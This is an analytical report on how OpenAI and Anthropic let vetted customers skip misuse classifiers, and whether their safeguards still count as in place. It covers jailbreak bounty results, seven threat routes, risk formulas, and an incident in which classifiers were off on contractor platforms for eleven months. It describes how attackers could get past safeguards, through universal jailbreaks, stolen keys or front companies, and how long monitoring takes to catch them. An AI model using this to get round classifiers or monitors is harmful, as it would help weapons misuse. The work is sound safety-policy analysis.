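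The lack of a stated threshold matters most for trust-based access. For robustness, OpenAI could set a measurable threshold, such as the hours an expert needs to find a working jailbreak. The GPT-5 red-teamers needed about eight hours for each report, and most reports contained nothing practically useful. Trust has no obvious equivalent, though OpenAI could set a maximum rate at which false applicants pass its checks, or a minimum standard for how institutions supervise their staff. It has published neither.

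OpenAI gave several reasons for leaving room for judgement: many safeguards need more research, it wants to tailor them to specific risks, and it expects to revise the framework, which its announcement calls a "living document", as it learns. These are good reasons not to prescribe a particular identity check or classifier, which might soon be out of date. They do not explain why OpenAI could not state how much risk it would tolerate while leaving the choice of safeguards open. Anthropic's equivalent-assurance test leaves that choice open but sets a benchmark.

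Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed the first framework, was more pessimistic about the safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he called the new version a "rather large retreat on the commitments", though he conceded that both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had reduced the risk. He expected identity checks and limited deployment to make misuse much harder, but argued that nobody knows how to make such defences robust, so they would probably only reduce the risk and buy time.

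Vetting users can make enforcement more effective even when it fails to identify a bad actor in advance. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would stop attackers, because they could use several accounts. But a university with a service agreement cannot easily return under another name.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI does not need this general relaxation to exempt a customer, because it already accepts trust-based access as a way to meet the requirements in full.

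## May 2025: Anthropic declares ASL-3 met with some customers exempt

Anthropic first had to satisfy its own equivalent-assurance test in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. In its safeguards report that month, Anthropic argued that it met the whole ASL-3 Deployment Standard, including the requirements for exemptions. It cited tests involving hundreds of attackers as evidence for its classifiers, but only briefly described how it vets exempt customers.

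### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

The standard's overall requirement is robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a capability, which Anthropic acknowledged could reasonably be interpreted in several ways. It chose a largely qualitative reading, under which it had to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in those paths. It counted only harm beyond what an attacker could have caused with the tools available in 2023.

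Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of its policy. One would require it to guard against every path to harm, including very unlikely ones, and the other would require safeguards that are 100% effective against the paths it had identified. Anthropic pointed out that the policy calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be unnecessary if nobody could get past the defences. The policy also describes risk governance as "proportional" and "iterative", so Anthropic thought the policy could not require extraordinarily restrictive measures whose burdens were out of proportion to their benefits.

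These are good arguments against demanding perfection, but they leave open how much protection is enough. Anthropic could have chosen a standard short of perfection, such as a minimum number of hours a skilled attacker should need to find a universal jailbreak, but "significant obstacles" has no such minimum. Anthropic did name a concrete goal. When it wrote the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it promised to change that.

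Anthropic's reading also makes exemptions easier to justify. It has to show only that attackers are unlikely to use exempt accounts or would face significant obstacles if they tried. If it had to close every path, it would have to rule out misuse of every exempt account.

Anthropic assumed an attacker with basic technical training who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It based this profile on advice from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and other experts. A single answer would not be enough for such a novice, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave most of the model's abilities intact. It stated in its launch announcement that the measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

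Anthropic was less sure how much time an attacker would need. A novice might get a good plan from the model in a short session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, though it expected the classifiers to reduce that risk too. Leaving them out matters more for exempt accounts, which have no classifiers, because monitors may not detect a short burst of misuse until it is over.

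### Seven routes to dangerous help

Anthropic divided the danger into seven "threat variants" and explained why it considered each one unlikely or rare:

| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a strong universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks are hard to discover, and Anthropic can usually fix them quickly |
| 2 | Discovers a secret one alone | The attacker would have to find it well before the many people who report or publish jailbreaks |
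| 3 | Gets a secret one from someone else, for example on a black market | The seller and other buyers would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it risks detection |
| 4 | Becomes a trusted customer or exploits one | Vetting, security requirements and monitoring |
| 5 | Steals the model | Security controls |
| 6 | Uses a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available | Theft is difficult, and Anthropic would probably notice the copy and act |
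| 7 | Asks seemingly harmless questions that add up to dangerous help | The classifiers are designed to block this |

Anthropic considered variant 1 by far the most important, and the classifiers address it directly. Variant 4 is the only one in which Anthropic itself has removed the classifiers.

### How an attacker could exploit an exemption

An attacker might first try to get an exemption as a trusted customer. Because Anthropic exempted only organisations it already knew and had vetted, a lone novice would need a real or convincingly fake organisation and a history of good behaviour as a customer. A well-funded group could set up a front company, but this would take time and leave evidence.

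Alternatively, the attacker could exploit a customer that Anthropic had already approved, for example by stealing its key. Against this, Anthropic relied on its security requirements, its monitoring and the search for leaked keys. The search can find a key that a thief sells or posts, but probably not one the thief keeps for personal use. Anthropic would then have to notice something odd in the customer's traffic.

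Anthropic did not discuss dishonest insiders at an approved laboratory, such as a student who is allowed to use the key and whose questions might look much like honest colleagues' questions.

Anthropic concluded that its vetting process "creates significant obstacles" to this variant and makes it unlikely overall. This wording follows its reading of the general standard, but the trusted-user criterion requires equivalent assurance. In its companion report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic claimed to have met the goal of "establishing criteria" for differentiated access, which is only half of the trusted-user criterion. Its discussion of access controls in the two reports does not compare the protection vetting provides with what the classifiers would have provided.

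One of Anthropic's experiments gives an idea of what an attacker could gain. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days. Eight could only search the internet, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak found by an expert. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience then scored the plans.

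The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with internet search alone. Anthropic took this as evidence that this jailbreak badly damaged the model's abilities, but warned that others might not. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems, which makes its poor result a little more convincing.

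An exempt customer's model still has refusal training, which the unguarded model in the experiment lacked. But that training is weak on its own, so a dishonest person with an exemption might get nearly as much help as the most successful group did.

### Fewer reasons to look for jailbreaks

Anthropic also used exemptions to support its case on variant 1. It expected few people to have a strong incentive to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers block a narrow range of uses and legitimate users can apply for exceptions. Without that option, the virologist who wants to grow more virus might search for wording that gets past the classifier and share it with colleagues, and an attacker could then find it.

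The argument is plausible, but Anthropic gave no evidence for the size of the effect, which also depends on how easily scientists can get an exemption. A researcher without an established relationship with Anthropic still has a reason to look for a way around the classifier. Making exemptions easier to get would remove that reason for more people, but it would also create more exempt accounts for an attacker to exploit.

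Exemptions do not affect people who look for jailbreaks for money or as a challenge. Anthropic offered these people between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It calculated that the top reward would pay $520 an hour to someone who needed 50 hours, and planned to check whether black-market buyers were paying more.

Anthropic later offered blocked users some less risky alternatives that can resolve a mistaken block without an exemption. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* suggests switching to Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model with different safety measures. It also advises developers to leave out encoded text, such as hexadecimal strings, that the classifiers can mistake for a disguised attack.

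### The evidence for the classifiers

Anthropic's main evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model typically supplied, and gave participants feedback. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and only four of them answered all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average.

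A method that had worked on seven questions still needed at least three more hours of effort to answer the eighth. Participants also had an advantage a real novice would lack, because the grader told them when an answer contained the right details.

Someone might get answers to all eight questions by using different methods for different questions. In a 2026 post on its newer classifiers, Anthropic wrote that people had found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first generation. It may have given the number as one because it counted only methods that worked on all eight questions.

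The jailbreaks also tended to produce poorer answers. Across all eight questions, the successful ones earned about 70% as many points as the unguarded model. Anthropic described the unguarded model's scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the successful jailbreaks averaged slightly more, with 4.8 points to its 4.4. Anthropic noted that participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they might have got more detail if they had kept trying.

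An earlier test had a similar result. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype with ten questions and offered up to $15,000. In over 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. However, the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did. One apparent success was due to an error in the software around the classifier, which delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

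Anthropic acknowledged that these results had limits. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the tests and were tuned to interrupt fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. Some questions are also easier to jailbreak than others, and attackers learn over time. The public challenge covered chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones.

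Anthropic partly filled this gap by testing its release candidate, the version it was preparing to deploy. In one test, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer in earlier outside testing. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, blocked 93.1%. In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them.

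High scores on old attacks show that the new classifiers learned from known failures, but a determined attacker would keep trying new methods until one worked. Anthropic therefore also measured how quickly it could repair the classifiers. It generated variations on attacks from the first half of a red-teaming dataset and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half then fell from 11% to 0.53%.

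Anthropic could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deployment could take days. The repair disadvantaged legitimate users by raising the false alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless training examples could lower that rate.

Anthropic expected a strong public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. It based this forecast on how hard jailbreaks are to find and how quickly they are fixed, but did not publish a calculation. The estimate is reassuring mainly if an attacker needs steady help for weeks, since each fix would interrupt the work. Someone misusing an exempt account would not face those interruptions until Anthropic noticed, because the classifiers are off for that account every day.

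### The evidence for the vetting

Anthropic's safeguards report has a two-sentence section on access controls and mentions the individual checks only briefly elsewhere. An appendix that matches evidence to each part of the ASL-3 standard lists only that section as support for the trusted-user criterion.

The public version contains no error rate for the vetting, no red-team test of it, no count of exempt customers and no indication of whether Anthropic had ever rejected an applicant. More is public about the classifiers, including how many people attacked them, how long the successful attackers needed and how the tested version differed from the deployed one.

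Anthropic redacted proprietary information, details that could help attackers and preliminary analyses from the published report, so the internal version may contain better evidence on vetting. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the exact checks would help dishonest applicants prepare and naming exempt customers would give thieves a list of targets. Publishing the total number of exempt customers or the share of applicants rejected would reveal much less.

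Anthropic planned to judge its access controls after launch partly by reports of leaked credentials, especially from exempt organisations. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The list of developments to monitor includes changes in the number of potential attackers but not growth in the number of exempt customers.

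### Later results on classifiers and vetting

Anthropic has since published much more evidence about its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compared four systems by asking testers to get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

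| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Quick first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

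Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system in about 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. The system requires about 1% more computation, according to Anthropic. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found only about four such vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so part of the improvement in robustness could be due to chance.

Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks that the best attackers would find. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with the quick first check, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

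The same paper gives reason for caution about the 2025 experiment in which a jailbreak made the model much less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 as it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack, but only to 49% with the other. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

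The classifiers have also become more important as models have improved. In May 2025, Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. By August 2026, Anthropic's own tests had found that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", according to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* estimated that Fable 5's first safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones.

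There are now more ways to get an exemption than in May 2025, when Anthropic described vetting customers it already knew. In 2026 it invited applications for grants for rare disease research and told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme, and computer security teams have a separate programme. In mid-2026 Anthropic aimed to announce decisions for the security programme within two business days, which is probably enough time to confirm that an organisation exists but hardly enough to examine how it supervises its staff.

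Monitoring rules have become more specific. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models, which it reserves for vetted organisations, for 30 days to look for misuse. It is also preparing a system that would run automated safety checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure, which could let customers with strict confidentiality rules use the models while still being monitored. Anthropic describes those with access to Mythos 5.2 only as "a set of vetted organizations", and publishes no test of the vetting alongside the model's benchmark scores.

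## Whether safeguards can be in place when some users are exempt

Anthropic exempted some customers from its classifiers while claiming to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and OpenAI planned to give life scientists similar access. Whether a company can still say that its required safeguards are in place depends on what "in place" means. It could mean that the classifiers apply to every user, that the system as a whole is adequately protected, or that the public version is.

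The wording of both frameworks best fits the whole-system reading. On that reading, an exemption is consistent with the claim that safeguards are in place if other controls make up for the missing classifier, but neither company published enough evidence in 2025 to show that they do.

### Three readings of "in place"

The most relevant wording comes from Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025:

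| Reading | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every user faces the classifier | Excluded: trusted users may get "a version of the model with reduced safeguards" | Excluded: "one or more" of three claims, including trust in users, can cover a route to harm |
| The whole system has enough protection | Supported: "overall system" and "equivalent levels of assurance" | Supported: the risk "associated with the proposed deployment" |
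| Only general access counts | Supported for attack tests, which cover "generally accessible systems"; excluded for the rest of the standard | Excluded: safeguards must be ready before "external deployment" |

Both companies expressly allow a standard to cover users without putting them through a classifier. A member of the public who hears that a model has ASL-3 protections would probably assume that every user faces them, and some of the wording supports that assumption, since Anthropic's deployment standards cover both customers and employees.

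In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour their capability thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception. He accepts that good evidence can justify relaxing a rule, but wants a much higher bar, especially while a decision is pending. The same worry applies to exemptions, and is an argument for holding companies to the strictest reading. However, an exception is less suspect if the company wrote it into its policy before it needed it, and Anthropic had published its trusted-user criterion seven months before it first claimed to have met the standard.

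Judging the safeguards as a whole fits the rules' stated purpose. Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards were meant to reduce a model's risk "to acceptable levels", and OpenAI judges how likely severe harm is after accounting for its safeguards. But neither company can average risk across its users, because Anthropic had a separate criterion for trusted users and OpenAI must address every plausible known route to harm.

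Under the general-access reading, a company would have to protect only the version that anyone can use. The trusted-user criterion would then have had no purpose, because the standard would not have covered trusted users anyway. Anthropic also required its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. In its safeguards report, Anthropic argued that it met the standard and counted the abuse of an exemption among the threats it had to address. OpenAI's rule applies to any external deployment, which presumably includes access for a single university laboratory.

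### An honest virologist and a stolen key

Suppose Anthropic exempts a university laboratory from its biology classifiers but stores the laboratory's traffic and checks it offline every day. For six weeks, a virologist there asks how to grow more of a virus for a vaccine. She gets full answers and uses them only for the vaccine.

If every user must face the classifier, Anthropic's claim that safeguards were in place became false when the exempt user asked her first question, even though nobody was in danger. If the safeguards are judged as a whole system, the claim is true only if Anthropic had already shown that its other controls were good enough. Her good conduct cannot replace that evidence, because Anthropic could not have known about it when it granted the exemption. If only general access counts, her account does not affect whether the claim is true.

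A thief then copies the laboratory's key from an unlocked laptop. He starts with questions like hers, but on the ninth day he asks how to get an order past a DNA supplier's safety screening. The monitor flags the question, and Anthropic's staff cancel the key within an hour. By then he has answers to 25 of the 60 questions he had planned to ask.

If the claim that safeguards are in place means that they apply to every user, the exemption had already made it false, so the theft makes no difference. A weakness of this reading is that it treats a carefully controlled exemption and a reckless one as the same breach.

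If the claim is about the whole system, one theft does not prove it false, just as one successful jailbreak does not prove that a classifier is useless. Anthropic would need to know how often thieves obtain such keys, whether nine days is a typical delay and how much 25 answers would help an attacker.

On the general-access reading, Anthropic's safeguards would be in place even if the thief had used the key unnoticed for a year. It is hard to see why a policy against catastrophic misuse would not cover such use.

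### What would show equivalence

To show that the controls on an exempt account are as good as the classifier, a developer would need to estimate four things:

- **Bad approvals:** how often its vetting admits an organisation that intends harm, or one with a dishonest member.
- **Compromised accounts:** how often an outsider gains use of an honest organisation's account.
- **Time to detection:** how long someone can misuse an account before the developer notices and cuts off access.
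- **Help before detection:** how far the answers obtained in that time advance an attack.

The rates of bad approvals and compromised accounts together give q, the chance that a malicious person gains use of the account in a given year. The time to detection and the help obtained by then largely determine s, the chance that this person gets enough help to cause severe harm. The exemption is equivalent if

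q(exempt) × s(exempt) ≤ q(ordinary) × s(ordinary)

where "ordinary" means the same laboratory with the classifier on and no special vetting.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary account has a 2 in 1,000 chance of having a malicious user each year, and that a malicious user who faces the classifier succeeds 0.5% of the time. The combined risk is 1 in 100,000. If vetting and better key security halve the chance of a malicious user for an exempt account, but removing the classifier doubles that user's chance of success to 1%, the risk is still 1 in 100,000, equivalent to that of an ordinary account. If slow monitoring instead allows a 4% chance of success, the risk rises to 1 in 25,000, four times as high.

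A developer could measure parts of this. It could test its vetting by submitting false applications. It could also give testers a valid key and have them imitate first a scientist and then an attacker, to see how long monitoring takes to detect the change. Biologists could then grade the answers the testers obtained before losing access and compare them with answers from a model without safeguards. Rates of real theft and insider misuse would be harder to estimate because the events are rare and the people responsible try to hide them.

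OpenAI, which does not require equivalence, could compare the same estimates with a tolerable level of risk, but it has not published one.

### Why "unlikely" is weaker than "equivalent"

Anthropic concluded in its safeguards report that abuse of an exemption was "overall unlikely". In the invented example, a 1 in 25,000 chance is unlikely, but the exemption still makes the account four times as dangerous. Showing that abuse is unlikely therefore doesn't show that the risk is equivalent to what it would have been if the classifier had stayed on.

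Misuse through an exemption may be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the quality of the controls. Attackers might not know that exemptions exist, or the developer might have granted only a few. Those circumstances can change even if the vetting stays the same. Vetting that is as effective as the classifier does not guarantee that harm is unlikely either, because the classifier itself may be poor.

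The policy also required equivalent "assurance", which means justified confidence that risk is low, as well as low risk itself. A company without controls may have a safe year because nobody attacked it, but that gives it no good reason to expect the next year to be safe.

### Whether confidential evidence fills the gap

Anthropic could reply that the missing comparison is in the unredacted version of its report.

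The published appendix gives this reply only limited support. Anthropic says it has documented its evidence internally for two other parts of the standard, on threat modelling and on models hosted by partners. It does not say this about trusted users, though that does not prove it never made the comparison.

Even if the confidential evidence exists, it can persuade only those who see it. Anthropic promised to share a minimally redacted safeguards report with some of its staff and summaries with most others. The underlying report also had to go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An independent reviewer could give outsiders much of the same reassurance by examining the evidence in confidence and publishing only a verdict on equivalence, perhaps with approximate error rates. That would not tell a dishonest applicant which checks to prepare for.

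Confidential evidence also cannot cover risks that the company has overlooked, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic pays contractors, hired through outside vendors, to converse with its models and judge their answers. The blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms the contractors used from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed a model under ASL-3, until April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August 2026.

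This had the same effect as an exemption, although it was not one under the policy because Anthropic never decided to trust these people with unguarded models. The substitute controls were weak. The vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic found that many of them could not have screened out even people seeking known, rather than novel, weapons. Anthropic's reviewers saw none of the unlogged traffic.

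Under the every-user reading, Anthropic's claim to have its safeguards in place was false throughout those eleven months. The whole-system reading doesn't support the claim either, because Anthropic had nothing equivalent to the missing classifiers on these platforms. The general-access reading would allow the gap because the contractors were not members of the general public.

Anthropic had planned for this kind of failure. In its May 2025 report, it promised to inventory its models across products and check that the classifiers and other controls still worked. It also wrote that it would treat an outage that led to harmful answers as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such outages to be rare.

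After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent during the period. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

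That conclusion is plausible, but the search was weakest for red-teaming conversations, where an attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. None of the 30 red-teaming conversations sampled was concerning, but at the 95% confidence level that result is still compatible with almost one in ten of all such conversations being concerning.

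In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to steal a key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. The several weeks are the relevant figure for judging whether safeguards are equivalent, because an attacker can collect answers until the developer notices.

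Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026, did not consider these platforms as a possible source of risk, even though its writers had access to confidential information. The company has since raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk at that time from "very low" to "low", a change that rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

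### Adding exempt users to a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Engineers in other industries use safety cases, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies them to AI misuse with this definition. The paper distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability and arguing that controls prevent people from using that capability. A laboratory exempt from classifiers is a different environment from the public service, so it needs its own argument about controls.

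*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could make this kind of argument with numbers. Specialists write a set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many hours each person needs. A separate team tries to get around identity checks after a ban. The developer uses that team's results to add hours to the red team's times, because a real attacker would have to open new accounts.

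The researchers put these results into a model of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The risk added by the AI model is R with the guarded model available minus R with no AI model.

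Safeguards reduce the risk by costing attackers time. If E(r) is the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, and an attacker makes Q requests per day with an unguarded model, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but only after the extra time E(r), and some attackers will give up first.

Clymer and colleagues do not model an exempt group, though they mention in an appendix that developers could verify university virologists and give them access to dangerous capabilities. Their example would not cover such users as it stands, because it relies on the claim that the safeguards in deployment are at least as hard to evade as those the red team faces. The safeguards for an exempt laboratory would be easier to evade.

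One way to extend the model is to calculate the risk from exempt accounts separately and add it to the risk from the public version. An attacker who uses an exempt account does not need to evade the classifier, but has to spend some time K getting in, by passing the vetting or stealing a key. If monitors end the access after a further time τ, then approximately

p_exempt(K + t) = p_unguarded(t), for t up to τ

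After detection, the attacker has to continue with the public version or other tools. Better vetting and key security increase K and reduce the number of attempts that gain access. Better monitoring reduces τ, and p_unguarded(τ) measures how dangerous the help obtained before detection could be.

The effort needed to get past a classifier, E(r), tends to grow with the number of questions, while the effort needed to gain exempt access, K, is spent only once. The successful attackers in Anthropic's public challenge took 50 hours on average to get eight answers. If each further question took another three hours, 60 questions would take about 206 hours. A thief who can steal a key in 20 hours would save most of that time, but someone who needs 500 hours to set up a convincing front organisation would be better off looking for a jailbreak. For a dishonest scientist already working at the laboratory,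 K is close to zero.

Attackers can also switch to exempt accounts, which become more attractive by comparison as classifiers improve and E(r) grows. A developer would therefore have to reassess its exemptions after improving its public safeguards, even if it had not exempted anyone new.

The time allowed for a response would also need to change. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. An exempt account has no classifier from the first day, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how quickly monitors notice a malicious user.

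The researchers describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and it does not settle how to handle attacks that need only a little help. Both limits matter more for exempt accounts, which let an attacker collect many answers quickly and may attract skilled insiders or well-funded groups. Even so, a developer can test for equivalence without knowing the total risk. When the same laboratory is compared with and without the classifier, the damage D cancels out, and red teams can at least partly measure the remaining quantities.

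### Independent reviews

There is no known independent review from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests classifier exemptions against either company's framework, although one may exist. Outside reviewers have looked at related questions. Coggins and colleagues examined how far OpenAI's framework binds the company, and NTI asked what vetting OpenAI would use for biologists.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that outsiders can usefully check part of a company's risk assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence in its February 2026 risk report, but objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Reviewers of exemptions could similarly accept Anthropic's account of its vetting and still question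 whether the evidence establishes equivalence.

For its August report, Anthropic also used its model Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal documents and messages and look for omissions. The model acknowledged its conflict of interest before criticising parts of the draft, and Anthropic published the criticisms. None of the criticisms that The Next Web describes are about exemptions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's position he would at least request one next time.

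## 2026: the rewritten company frameworks and the new legal rules

Anthropic dropped its equivalent-assurance test when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still allows trusted users to be exempt from classifiers, but it no longer specifies how good the replacement controls must be. OpenAI's framework still accepts trust-based access, though the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. Laws in California and the European Union now attach legal consequences to what developers publish about their safeguards.

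### What is left of the trusted-user criterion

Anthropic replaced the seven criteria of its ASL-3 Deployment Standard with a table. For each capability threshold, one column lists "our plan as a company" and another lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. The earlier standard also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

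For these models, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, red-teaming, bug bounties, security controls and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and is the latest known version, uses the same wording. It does not contain the phrase "equivalent levels of assurance".

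Anthropic now explicitly names classifier exemptions in its summary of the protections, whereas readers of the 2025 policy had to infer that "a version of the model with reduced safeguards" could mean one without classifiers. But the term access controls is still broad enough to cover both a short online form and a month-long investigation of a laboratory.

Anthropic requires its classifiers to be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders can interpret that standard to some extent because Anthropic published its tests of those classifiers. It set no such minimum for access controls, only a general promise to keep its measures "equally or more robust" over time. Anthropic has published so little about how well its vetting worked in 2025 that outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting has become weaker.

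Anthropic's web page listing changes to its policy still includes an older description of the vetting. In October 2024 the company wrote there that it would assess potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, and that vetting would act as a "compensating control" when a partner needed adjusted safeguards. "Compensating" suggests that vetting should make up for what the exemption removes, which is close to the old test. However, Anthropic introduced the whole description as non-binding.

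### A commitment, a plan or a recommendation

The ASL-3 protections are a weaker company commitment than before. Anthropic calls them a plan in the heading above them, but a footnote to that heading describes the column as a summary of "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". Anthropic puts its recommendations in the other column and says that it cannot commit to following those alone.

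Outside the section with this footnote, version 3.4 mentions trusted users only in an old changelog entry. The underlying commitment must therefore be in another document, such as the May 2025 announcement of the ASL-3 protections, which the table links to, or one of the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months.

The rule on Risk Reports determines how firmly Anthropic has bound itself. When it describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The consequences of a weak exemption have therefore changed:

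| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required of the replacement controls | Equivalent assurance | No specific level |
| If the controls fall short | The model does not meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard | Anthropic reports any noteworthy change, generally in its next Risk Report |
| Regular internal approval | At least once a year | With each Risk Report |
| Outside review of substance | Not required | Required in limited circumstances |

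Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The third version explains that Anthropic gave up this approach because the overall risk depends on several developers, and if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes another justification for the change. If reaching a threshold triggers very burdensome measures, a company has a reason not to admit that it has reached it, which could mislead the public about the risk.

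Neither argument gives much reason to drop the test for exemptions. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It feared it could not manage alone the measures required at higher levels. In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic also objects that lists of specific controls are too rigid for future models. But the test required equivalent assurance and left Anthropic free to choose the controls that would achieve it.

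### The recommendation as a replacement test

Anthropic recommends that AI developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using their products or stealing their models. This recommendation could serve part of the old test's purpose. An exempt laboratory uses the developer's product, so the argument would have to cover the laboratory's account too. This fits the whole-system reading of what it means for safeguards to be in place.

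The recommendation is stricter than equivalence in one respect, because vetting that merely matches a poor classifier might not satisfy it.

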